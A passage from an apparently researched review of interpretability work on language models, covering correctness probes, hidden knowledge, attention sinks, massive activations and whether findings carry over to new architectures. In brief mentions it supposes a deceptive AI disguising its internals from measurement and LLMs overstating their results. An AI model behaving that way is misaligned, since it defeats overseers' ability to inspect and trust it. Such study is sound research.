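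Earlier studies had mostly probed the last token of the answer or of the question. Orgad and colleagues probed the tokens that decide whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one version of Mistral on trivia, a probe on the exact answer reached 0.85, compared with 0.71 for a probe on the last token of the whole response and 0.75 for the best method that used only output probabilities. For Llama 3 the advantage was smaller, at 0.83 against 0.79.

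A probe on Mistral's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached 0.76. Those activations seem to carry some information about whether the model will be able to answer.

The probes were much less useful on questions unlike those in their training data. Probes trained on one set of questions and tested on another usually scored above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal of truth, because the output probabilities alone usually did just as well. The probes did better only when the two sets needed similar skills, such as two collections of trivia. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models have several signals for different kinds of correctness. A company therefore can't count on a detector trained on trivia to work on arithmetic, and an alignment researcher can't count on it to detect lies.

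The team also asked each trivia question 30 times and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. A separate probe was fairly good at identifying questions that drew many different answers (AUC 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at identifying those where the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). This is bad for users, because asking again won't expose an error that the model repeats every time.

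These are all probe results, so they show that the information is present, not that the models use it. In a final experiment, the researchers used their main probe to choose among the 30 answers. This improved accuracy, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some of the groups where the model had no clear preference for the correct answer. But because the probe chose the answers, the improvement doesn't show that the model itself uses the information.

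### Correct answers that the model does not give

Several of the same researchers then asked how much a model's activations contain that its answers leave out. To measure this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, first had to define knowledge. They take a question, collect correct and incorrect answers, and check every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

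*K* = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

The result depends on whether the scores are external or internal. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of generating "True" when asked whether the answer is right. Internal scores can use activations, and here they came from a linear probe. Gekhman and colleagues call it hidden knowledge when an internal score gives a higher *K* than any external one.

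One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 was most likely to write "BMW". Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gave eight pairs, and the model assigned the correct answer a higher probability in only three of them. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

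The full test used about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label and a book's author. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion weights, and added the correct answer if it was not among them. The probe gave a higher *K* than the best external score for every model and every kind of fact. On average *K* was 40% higher, but it was 57% higher for Gemma and only 14% higher for Llama.

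In 7.2% of the questions, the correct answer never appeared in 1,000 samples and had a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Such missing answers limit how much the probe can improve the answers users get. Taking the model's most likely word at each step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time, and using the probe to select from the 1,000 samples raised that only to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the samples had always included the correct answer.

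By the definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if the internal score beats every possible external score, but the study tested only three external scores. The size of the gap depends partly on how well people question the model. Llama's gap was small largely because asking "is this true?" worked well for that model, and a better question might close more of the gap in the others.

People usually object to probes because the model may not use the information they find. In this study, that unused information is the finding, since the probe identified answers that the model failed to state. A method that extracts such answers from the activations would also be useful for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's imaginary Alice gave up on. But Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions with known answers, which nobody would have for the hardest cases, and a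 model that fails to produce a name is very different from one that conceals it.

### How a model separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones

When chatbots lack the information to answer a question, they sometimes decline and sometimes make up an answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for what determines which they do. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

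To search the activations they used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large list. They found one direction that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. The first responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and the second to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The best directions were in the middle layers. (Training these extra networks takes effort that may not always be necessary. Judging by its title, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the feed-forward memories already in the model are almost as easy to interpret.)

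Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" direction to the activations, the model declined almost every question. When they removed that direction from all the weights that write to the residual stream, it declined far fewer than before. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. They used ten random directions from the autoencoder as a control.

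They also found part of how these directions affect the answer. In Gemma 2, as in the account by Meng and colleagues, information about a subject gathers at the last token of its name, and later attention heads move it to the end of the prompt. Adding the "unknown" direction made those heads attend less to the name, even a familiar one, and adding the "known" direction made them attend more. This suggests one way false answers might arise. If the "known" direction becomes active on a name the model has little information about, the later heads may attend more to that name even though the facts needed for the answer aren't there.

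On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the same "unknown" direction was active more often and the "known" direction less often, as expected. Of the findings about factual errors, this comes closest to a mechanism that predicts new cases. However, the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1, and the team had to add a vector about twice as long as the activation it was changing. A change that large may not resemble anything that happens when the model runs normally.

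The team found the directions in the version of Gemma 2 that had only learned to predict text, but the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version. So training a model to admit ignorance seems to have used a distinction that was already there. This matters for the dispute over practical research because a company that wants fewer false answers needs to know what such training changes. But the work was only partly practical in origin. Ferrando and colleagues did their study in a programme that trains alignment researchers, and alignment grants from Open Philanthropy supported both Meng's team and Orgad's.

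### An explanation that does not look inside

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, traces false answers to how developers train and score models, without studying activations. Its examples are questions about Kalai. The researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

Kalai and colleagues show that the goals of training would lead a model to produce errors even if its training text contained none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so no one can work out a person's birthday from a million others. A model that has learned what biographies look like will still fill in a plausible date.

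The second half is about scoring. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so developers who select models by their test scores will choose ones that guess. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

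These studies also define errors differently. Orgad and colleagues call any mistake a hallucination, including biased answers and faulty reasoning. *Innovation* (2026) explains an earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is a statement that the source of the training text could contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia does not hallucinate when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes, but it does when it states a truth that Wikipedia leaves out. The definition makes proofs possible, but it doesn't capture whether an answer is true, which is what a reader cares about.

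The statistical account reaches only the first of the four grades of knowledge, because it explains a regularity in behaviour without describing what happens between input and output. Its strength is that it does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction, so it could still apply to a very different kind of system. For the same reason, we learn nothing from it about transformers in particular.

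The two kinds of explanation are compatible. Training might leave a model prone to guess, while the directions that Ferrando and colleagues found affect whether it guesses about a particular name. But the two explanations can suggest different fixes. If a dissertation title never appeared in the training text, no probe can recover it, and the model can at best decline to answer or look it up. For the Volvo B58, a probe could pick out the right company from Gemma's activations, so better scoring might teach the model to answer "I don't know" about a fact it had stored.

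## What work on making models cheaper found about attention and activations

A large language model needs a lot of expensive memory to store its weights and a record of the text it is working on. Engineers can save memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely or by deleting the record of earlier text, but either can ruin its predictions. In finding out why, they helped explain an odd pattern in which attention heads often give most of their attention to a token that is irrelevant to the text.

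### Outlier features

Models usually store each number in 16 or 32 bits, and quantisation means storing it in fewer, often 8. In the simplest version, a program finds the largest activation in a table, scales the table so that this activation becomes 127, and rounds everything to whole numbers. If the largest activation is 1, the possible values are about 0.008 apart, and an activation of 0.2 is rounded to about 0.197. If a single activation is 60, the possible values are about 0.47 apart, and 0.2 is rounded to zero.

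*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such rounding hurts as models grow, using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (a perplexity of 12 is like guessing among 12 equally likely tokens). In a model with 13 billion weights, the simple method raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08. A model half the size had a lower perplexity, 14.59, with the same method.

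The damage came from outlier features, which are a few dimensions (fixed positions in each token's vector) where activations are up to 20 times larger than elsewhere. In small models they appeared only in some layers. Between 6 billion and 6.7 billion weights, the share of layers affected jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. The jump may not be due to size alone, because the smaller model was GPT-J and the larger one came from Meta, so they differed in other ways too. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted the outliers against perplexity instead of size, they found that the outliers spread smoothly as models got better at predicting text.

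The 6.7-billion-weight model produced about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, concentrated in six dimensions. When the researchers set the outlier dimensions to zero, at most seven per model, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random dimensions. The largest attention weight that a token gave to any other also fell, from an average of about 40% to about 20%, an early sign that very large activations were related to attention.

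The engineering problem was easy to solve without having to know what the outliers were for. Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and stored the other 99.9% of values in 8 bits. This brought the 13-billion-weight model back to a perplexity of 12.45 and roughly halved the memory needed. The smaller memory requirement let people with modest hardware run very large models, and may also have sped up AI development.

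### The first token as a sink

For every token, an attention head computes a key, which later tokens use to set their attention weights, and a value, which the head passes along. Chatbots store all the keys and values to avoid recomputing them, so memory use grows with the length of the conversation.

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tested the obvious way to save memory, which is to keep only the most recent keys and values. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book, the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a perplexity of 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

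Xiao and colleagues explained this by the softmax function, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one. A head that attends to names of medicines must still give weight to some tokens when the text has not mentioned any medicine. Suppose the scores for three tokens are 5, 0 and 0, and the 5 belongs to the first token. The softmax weights are then about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007. If the first token's value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If a program deletes the first token to save memory, the other two weights become 0.5 and 0.5. The head now adds about 75 times as much of each of their values, none of it useful. Llama 2 has hundreds of heads, so many may go wrong at once.

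Xiao and colleagues called a token that absorbs spare attention in this way an attention sink. The first token works well as a sink because every later token can attend to it. Their method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones. Models using it handled texts of 4 million tokens, but it does not give them access to text that has dropped out of the window.

Some models depended on the first tokens much less than others. Losing them raised the perplexity of Falcon, a 7-billion-weight model, only from 12.1 to 17.9 with a window of 2,048 tokens. The team also trained small models with a special token at the start of every text. A model trained this way needed only that token for stable output, whereas an ordinary model needed several first tokens. But without the special token, the specially trained model's perplexity was 1,235, far worse than the 27.9 of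 an ordinary model without its first tokens.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov described this pattern as "null attention" in 2019, before engineers saw it. Vig and Belinkov were studying attention for its own sake. But Xiao and colleagues showed what happens when the sink is removed, which is better evidence than a picture of attention weights.

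### Heads that do nothing

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), at the phone-chip maker Qualcomm, looked for the cause of the outliers that made quantisation difficult. In *Quantizable Transformers*, they report that over 97% of the outliers in BERT's last layers occurred at a separator marker, a full stop or a comma. The matching attention head gave these tokens nearly all its weight, but their value vectors were small, so the head left the residual stream almost unchanged.

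They proposed a chain of causes that links this behaviour to very large activations:

1. To add nothing, a head has to give almost all its weight to tokens with small values, so their scores must be much higher than the others. With 1,000 other tokens at a score of 0, a sink needs a score of about 11.5 to get 99% of the weight and about 13.8 to get 99.9%.
2. Layer normalisation rescales each vector before it reaches the head. To produce such a large difference after rescaling, the feed-forward layer before it has to write an enormous number into the vector.
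3. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, however large the difference in scores. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, and the outliers keep growing.

If this is right, models that have an easier way to add nothing should not develop large outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues trained models with two such methods. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, so a weight can be exactly zero. In BERT, this reduced the largest activation from 735 to 21.5. Storing BERT's numbers in 8 bits had raised its perplexity from 4.5 to about 1,300, but with clipped softmax it stayed at 4.5.

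The second alternative was a gate, a small network that multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. It worked in BERT and in three sizes of OPT, a family of models that predict the next word. Clipped softmax failed in the smallest OPT, where quantisation did more damage than it had with ordinary softmax, and the researchers could not explain why. In the largest OPT they tried, with 1.3 billion weights, the gate cut the 8-bit model's perplexity from 990 to 30, which is still much worse than the 12 it reached without quantisation.

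### A few enormous constants

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found activations that were much larger and much rarer. In one middle layer of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the largest activation was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in that layer were this extreme, and they appeared only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

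When the researchers set these four activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, perplexity went to infinity and average accuracy on five sets of questions dropped from 69% to 37%. When they instead set the activations to their average over other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.9%. So the model needs these activations to work, but they contain practically no information about the text it is processing.

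Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, unlike the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues had found, which are large at many. Sun and colleagues found ten outlier features in one Llama 2 model and 25 in another, and none was in the same dimension as a massive activation. Heads that do nothing therefore explain massive activations better than they explain the features that first caused trouble for quantisation.

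Sun and colleagues also found that attention gathers on the tokens with massive activations, and that these tokens add nearly the same vector to an attention head's output wherever they receive attention. They concluded that models use them to add a constant. To test this, they trained a small GPT-2 in which every head had an extra key and value that belonged to no token. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations.

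This leaves open whether heads need the constant or only a place to put spare attention. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving heads an extra key with its value fixed at zero, so that attention to it added nothing. In a model with about 60 million weights, 73% of heads used the extra key as a sink, meaning they gave it more than 30% of their attention on average. None used the first token as a sink, and the model predicted text just as well as before. When the team replaced the zero with larger and larger fixed values, the sink moved back to the first token. At least in small models, heads can do without the constant but seem to need somewhere to put attention where it has no effect.

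### Spare attention or too much mixing

Gu and colleagues attribute the need for a sink at least partly to the rule that attention weights sum to one. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to about 2% and made predictions slightly worse. In the 60-million-parameter model, they also tried dividing the sigmoid scores by their sum, and the sinks came back. This is good evidence for their explanation, because the two sigmoid versions differ only in whether the attention weights have to sum to one.

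Barbero and colleagues ask what a model gains from sinks. Attention mixes information between tokens at every layer, and after many layers of mixing the vectors for different tokens may become too similar to be useful. The researchers measure mixing by how much a small change to token *i* at the start can affect token *j* at the end. They prove that this effect is at most

*C*ᴸ × (sum over all paths from *i* to *j* of the product of the attention weights along the path)

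where *L* is the number of layers and *C* limits how much any one layer can magnify a change. (Each weight here is a total over the heads, with a small addition when a token passes information to itself.) For one path through three layers, weights of 0.5 give a product of 0.125, and weights of 0.01 give one in a million. If most heads put most of their attention on the first token, the weights between other tokens are small, and changes spread less.

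They tested this in Google's Gemma 7B by changing one word in a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change affected the other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the marker that begins every text. But removing the marker may also damage the model in other ways, and a badly damaged model might react more strongly to a changed word for reasons unrelated to mixing. In their own small models, which were trained with the marker always at the start, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

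Their other tests avoid this problem. They expected stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts. Small models trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost none, while those trained on longer stretches had many. They also found more sinks in the larger Llama 3.1 models than in the smallest. Spare attention could also explain the first result, because a head that should add nothing has more irrelevant tokens to ignore in a longer text. The sigmoid result doesn't settle which explanation is right either, because heads that can give every token a weight near zero can also avoid mixing. Xiangming Gu is an author of both papers, and Barbero and colleagues present their account as an addition to earlier work on how sinks form.

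One head in Gemma's first layer shows what both accounts have in common. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. The apostrophe has the largest value of any token in the example and the marker has the smallest, so the head changes the residual stream a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly at all when it attends to the marker. Barbero and colleagues compare this to an "if-else" statement in a computer program. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) bases its evidence on tasks of this type, in which a head should act only on a trigger.

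### Replacing the sink with a gate

A much larger test came from the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of attention. They were looking for better and more stable models, and the best variant used a gate on each head's output, much like the one from Qualcomm:

*Y*′ = *Y* ⊙ σ(*XW*)

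Here *Y* is the head's output for a token, *X* is that token's vector, and *W* is a trained matrix. The function σ turns each entry of the product of *X* and *W* into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A head with a gate near zero adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to. If heads use sinks because they have no other way to add almost nothing, the gate should make sinks unnecessary.

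The main comparison used models with 15 billion weights, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token, and 400 billion tokens of training text:

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation (average over layers) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate gate on each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| Same, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |
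| Same, but ignoring the text | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Gate on values instead of outputs | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |

The third row is the most useful control. Its gate cannot go below 0.5, so it cannot switch a head off, and the sink was almost as strong as with no gate. Perplexity still improved, so the gate has some benefit unrelated to sinks, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the extra non-linear step. The other rows also fit the account, because a head needs to switch off on some tokens and not others, and at different times from other heads. A gate that does not depend on the text, or is the same for every head, should therefore be a poorer substitute for the sink.

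Of the findings from work on cheaper models, this is the strongest candidate for a mechanism that predicts new cases. The account was based on BERT, Llama 2 and other existing models, and it correctly predicted what would happen in a new design that researchers trained from scratch, though the prediction could easily have failed.

The last row is harder to interpret. With a gate on the values, the largest activations fell by 88%, but the first token kept almost two thirds of its attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a model can have sinks without massive activations. If so, one step in Qualcomm's causal explanation is not essential, since heads can produce the necessary scores without such large activations.

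*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how massive activations lead some heads to attend to certain tokens in a common transformer design. A few early feed-forward layers greatly amplify token vectors that point in a certain direction. Normalisation then makes these vectors almost identical, so their keys are nearly constant, and the heads learn to match that constant key. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing one number in the first token's vector eliminated the massive activations in a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2. The first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from about 89% to 46%, which is still a lot for one token.

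Other interventions affected massive activations without affecting sinks. In a pilot study with small models, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate halved the largest activations but left the sink in place. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment that weakened the training signal passing through the values. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) held the massive activations fixed in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and concluded that whether they cause the sink depends on the architecture. Massive activations and sinks also coincide less reliably in models that replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*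 (2026). Massive activations are probably only one way for a model to build a sink.

During training, every later token that attends to the sink sends a correction back to the sink's value, and these corrections add up. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) argues that the gate weakens these corrections, which would reduce massive activations even if the attention weights stayed the same.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that moderately weakening attention sinks improved a model's results, but removing them completely made the results worse. Qiu and colleagues' best model had almost no sink, but it had a gate to use instead. Their results also suggest that sinks do little harm in normal use. On texts up to 32,000 tokens, the length they had trained for, models with and without the gate scored almost the same (79.8 and 79.5 on a standard test). After the team extended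 the limit to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated model scored 31.7. The team suspects that sinks adapt poorly when engineers change how a model encodes position, but has no rigorous explanation.

### What removable parts show

Engineers can also make a model cheaper to run by pruning it, which means deleting attention heads or whole layers. A model can run without some of its layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, which still reaches the end. If a pruned model still answers trivia questions well, one might conclude that the deleted layers contained no knowledge.

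That conclusion goes too far, because the test shows only that the model can answer those questions without those layers. Another layer may contain the same fact, as Hase and colleagues suggested when they found that edits work in many layers. If engineers train the model a little more after pruning, the remaining layers may also learn to make up for the loss. And a part that is useless on one test can be necessary on another. For example, deleting Gemma's apostrophe head might have almost no noticeable effect on a text without apostrophes.

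Poor performance after pruning is also an unreliable guide to where a model stores knowledge. Sun and colleagues ruined Llama 2's performance by setting just four activations to zero. Those activations are nearly the same for every text, so they cannot contain the answer to any particular question. Setting them to their average values instead did little harm, which showed that the model needed only constants there. Researchers who delete a layer or head to learn what it does should also try replacing its output with its average, because the rest of the network may never receive zeros there in normal use.

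### How models compute and what they know

Research on attention sinks explains a good deal about how transformers compute, but very little about what they have learned. It has not shown where a model stores a fact or why it gives one answer rather than another. Gu and colleagues fed Llama 3 random tokens instead of sentences, and 91% of its heads still had a sink, compared with 99% on ordinary text. Since sinks are nearly as common when the text is meaningless, studying them cannot reveal much about how the model interprets text.

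This work helps researchers avoid mistakes when they study knowledge and behaviour by other means. A large attention weight does not always show that a token matters to a prediction, because a head can put 98% of its attention on one token as a way of using none of the text. Researchers therefore have to look at the values as well as the weights. Sun and colleagues suggest that models with a built-in alternative to these attention sinks would have attention patterns that are easier to interpret.

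Sinks may also play a part in some behaviours. When Ferrando and colleagues pushed Gemma 2 towards treating a name as unknown, certain heads attended less to the name, and the model more often declined to answer. The attention those heads withdrew had to go to other tokens, and it may have gone to the opening marker, since the heads would then add almost nothing about the person. This is a guess, but a researcher could check it by measuring how much attention the same heads give the marker after real and invented names.

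## Whether the findings hold for later and more capable systems

Companies have since replaced nearly all the models behind the findings on bias, stored facts and attention sinks. Researchers can check whether what they learned from GPT-2 also holds for its many successors, but they can only argue by analogy about systems that nobody has built.

### What bacteria can teach about people

Molecular biology offers an analogy. Many of its founding discoveries came from the phage group, who chose to study bacteriophages, the viruses that attack bacteria, although some biologists doubted that anything so simple could teach them much. The group discovered restriction enzymes, which became the basis of genetic engineering, and Jacques Monod later used the bacterium *E. coli* to work out how genes regulate one another. Most of these findings also hold for humans, who have about 30 trillion cells rather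 than one.

A machine-learning researcher who uses this history to defend experiments on current AI also cites findings about neural networks that still hold. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Networks have since changed a lot and can now learn a task from a few examples, but adversarial examples still fool them, and training on such inputs is still the main remedy, though only a partial one. Around 2016, researchers found that a network trained on a lot of general data needs fewer examples to learn a new task, which is also still true.

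One objection to the comparison with biology is that all living things share ancestors, so biologists had a reason to expect their findings to carry over. The researcher replies that this reason looked obvious only afterwards, and that people may one day find an equally obvious one for neural networks. This counters the claim that findings can't carry over, but it gives no reason to expect that any particular finding will. The researcher also concedes that measurements would be unreliable for a deceptive AI far cleverer than people, because it might disguise its own internals. He or she thinks the aim should be never to reach that point.

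A commenter pointed out that the phage group already knew a great deal about humans and was looking for mechanisms that bacteria and humans share. The commenter imagined aliens who have never met the intelligent beings on Earth and study *E. coli* to learn about them. These aliens might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two and navigate by following chemicals.

The aliens would also conclude, correctly, that our genes are made of DNA. But they could not tell which of their conclusions about us were true by studying *E. coli* alone. If they also studied yeast and ferns, they could put more trust in whatever all three had in common. Researchers can do the same by looking for one finding in many different models. They need to, because adversarial examples and fast learning are only regularities in behaviour, and don't show that a layer or attention head with some job in one network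 has a counterpart in another.

### If the first dangerous AI is not an LLM

A 2026 forum post by someone planning to work on LLM alignment argues that much of that work would still be useful if the first AI capable of taking over was not an LLM. Tests that use only a system's answers would need no change. Methods that break activations into a few active parts, as sparse autoencoders do, should also work, because a general AI won't need all its knowledge for every task. Different AIs may also learn similar representations because they learn about the same world, an idea called the natural representation hypothesis. Steering might work too, but the writer has no principled reason to expect it.

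The post also argues that people, or more likely their AI coding assistants, could rerun good LLM experiments on the new system. This defends the questions and methods more than the results. If researchers must repeat an experiment to learn whether its result still holds, they have kept mainly software and know-how from the first one, which is roughly what Nardo wanted to save.

According to the post, research on chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, depends most on the architecture, because a system that doesn't reason in text has nothing comparable to read. The writer is more worried that a different kind of AI might not generalise from its training the way LLMs do. A questionnaire that reliably detects sycophancy in LLMs might then predict nothing about the new system's behaviour, even if researchers could run it unchanged. Nobody can say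 in advance how often this would happen.

LLM research could also help indirectly, since LLMs will probably do much of the work of building the systems that replace them. An LLM that overstates its results would do this work badly, so a way to correct overstatement would be useful even if no finding about LLMs applied to the new systems.

The move away from transformers may also be gradual. One commenter noted that engineers can easily add new types of layer to a residual stream and later remove the old ones, so it may not always be clear whether a model is still a transformer. Many current models already mix old and new types of layer.

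### The same facts in other models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues on 17 models, testing each on 100 facts that it completed correctly. In the GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward layers had large effects at the last token of the name, much as Meng and colleagues had reported. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the early attention layers mattered more.

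One of these was a small DeepSeek model that its makers built on Qwen and trained to reason in writing before answering. It had the same pattern as Qwen, so in this case reasoning training does not seem to have changed how the model recalls facts. Because the DeepSeek model came from Qwen, the two are not independent exceptions.

The tests gave conflicting results for Qwen. When Choe and colleagues restored the activations but kept the early attention layers at their noisy values, the effect barely fell, although it should have fallen a lot if those layers supplied the facts. They concluded that this test had failed to suppress attention properly. They then set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens still fitted the subject. This test again suggested that attention supplied the facts. But setting outputs to zero can damage a model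 for reasons unrelated to facts, as Sun and colleagues showed with four activations in Llama 2. Choe and colleagues also compared whole models that differ in both training data and design, so their study can't show which of these causes the difference in results.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared how different models arrange the same inputs, using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when the arrangements match. The models scored 0.875 before the layers where they settle on an answer and 0.274 after them. The researchers infer that findings about factual recall should carry over to other architectures, but findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. The Qwen result casts doubt on the first prediction, which would have led us to expect a better match. Two models can hold similar information at the same stage even if different components put it there.

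Models may differ in how they spread a mechanism across attention heads because some use grouped-query attention, a common way to save memory. In ordinary multi-head attention, every head computes its own keys and values, whereas in grouped-query attention several heads share them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) looked for three mechanisms in models of six sizes, from 160 million to 7 billion weights: factual recall, continuing a repeated pattern, and picking the right name after text like "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a coat to". In models with grouped-query attention, each mechanism was concentrated in one or two heads. In models with multi-head attention, each involved tens to hundreds of heads, and the most important ones changed between easy and hard inputs.

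This is some evidence against the fear that models become unreadable simply by growing, although six models are too few to separate the effects of size and design with much confidence. But the results in *Convergence Without Understanding* suggest almost the opposite. Intervening on the single most influential head flipped 43% to 63% of answers in models with ordinary attention, but only 20% in those with grouped-query attention. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the conflict. In both, the type of attention mattered, so findings about heads in GPT-2, which uses ordinary attention, may not apply to newer models that use grouped-query attention.

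### Massive activations in hybrid models

Attention sinks make a better test because researchers can explain them as well as describe them. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so attention the head doesn't need elsewhere goes to the sinks, which are usually tokens with massive activations. Linear attention, an alternative that uses less compute, has no softmax and compresses the text so far into a summary of fixed size. Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear combine softmax layers with linear attention layers. If the explanation is right, the massive activations in a hybrid should depend on where its softmax layers are.

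*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* shows that the findings hold for later and more capable systems. The researchers studied ten models in which one layer in 12 used softmax attention. In at least 99.4% of cases, the sink token's largest activation peaked immediately before a softmax layer. It mostly died down between those layers. When one layer in three used softmax, the activation stayed high between them, as it does in an ordinary transformer.

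The researchers also trained small models with a single softmax layer placed early, in the middle or late, and the peak moved with the layer. They found the same pattern in 12 public models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion weights. Some of these were built mostly from Mamba-2 layers, which process text step by step and do not use attention. In six of the hybrids, deleting only the four largest activations before each softmax layer cut average accuracy by 22% to 64%.

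Massive activations persist through most layers of Llama 2, but predicting the same for the hybrids would have been wrong. A reader who knew why the activations occur could still have guessed roughly where to look for them. The engineering remedy carried over less well than this explanation. An output gate like the one Qiu and colleagues had used shrank the peaks in hybrids without removing them, and Qwen3.5, which has such gates, still shows the pattern.

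There is less evidence about models without attention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes adaptations of steering vectors, knowledge editing and other methods to Mamba and RWKV, a similar design, "with varying success". Where these methods work, they show only that the methods can carry over to a different design. These models still learn mainly by predicting text, whereas Byrnes expects dangerous AI to get its abilities and goals in another way.

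### What researchers now find in frontier models

Most of these studies used models much smaller than the best ones on the market. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) looks for concepts that affect a model's answer without appearing in the text. It studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeats key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Their method improves on the logit lens, in which a researcher multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the model's output matrix and reads off the highest-scoring words. Like the test that Geva and colleagues applied to feed-forward values, this ignores any change in representation between the middle layers and the last. The new method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates that change. For each layer *ℓ*, the researchers measured how a small change to the residual stream *h* at token *t* affects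 the final layer at that token and every later token *t*′. They averaged this over a thousand prompts:

*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

The J-lens multiplies an activation by *J*(*ℓ*) before applying the output matrix. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the output matrix uses the second as the score for "spider", and the layers between the activation and the output move the first number into the second position. For an activation of (1, 0), the logit lens applies the output matrix directly and gives "spider" a score of 0. The J-lens first turns the activation into (0, 1), so "spider" scores 1.

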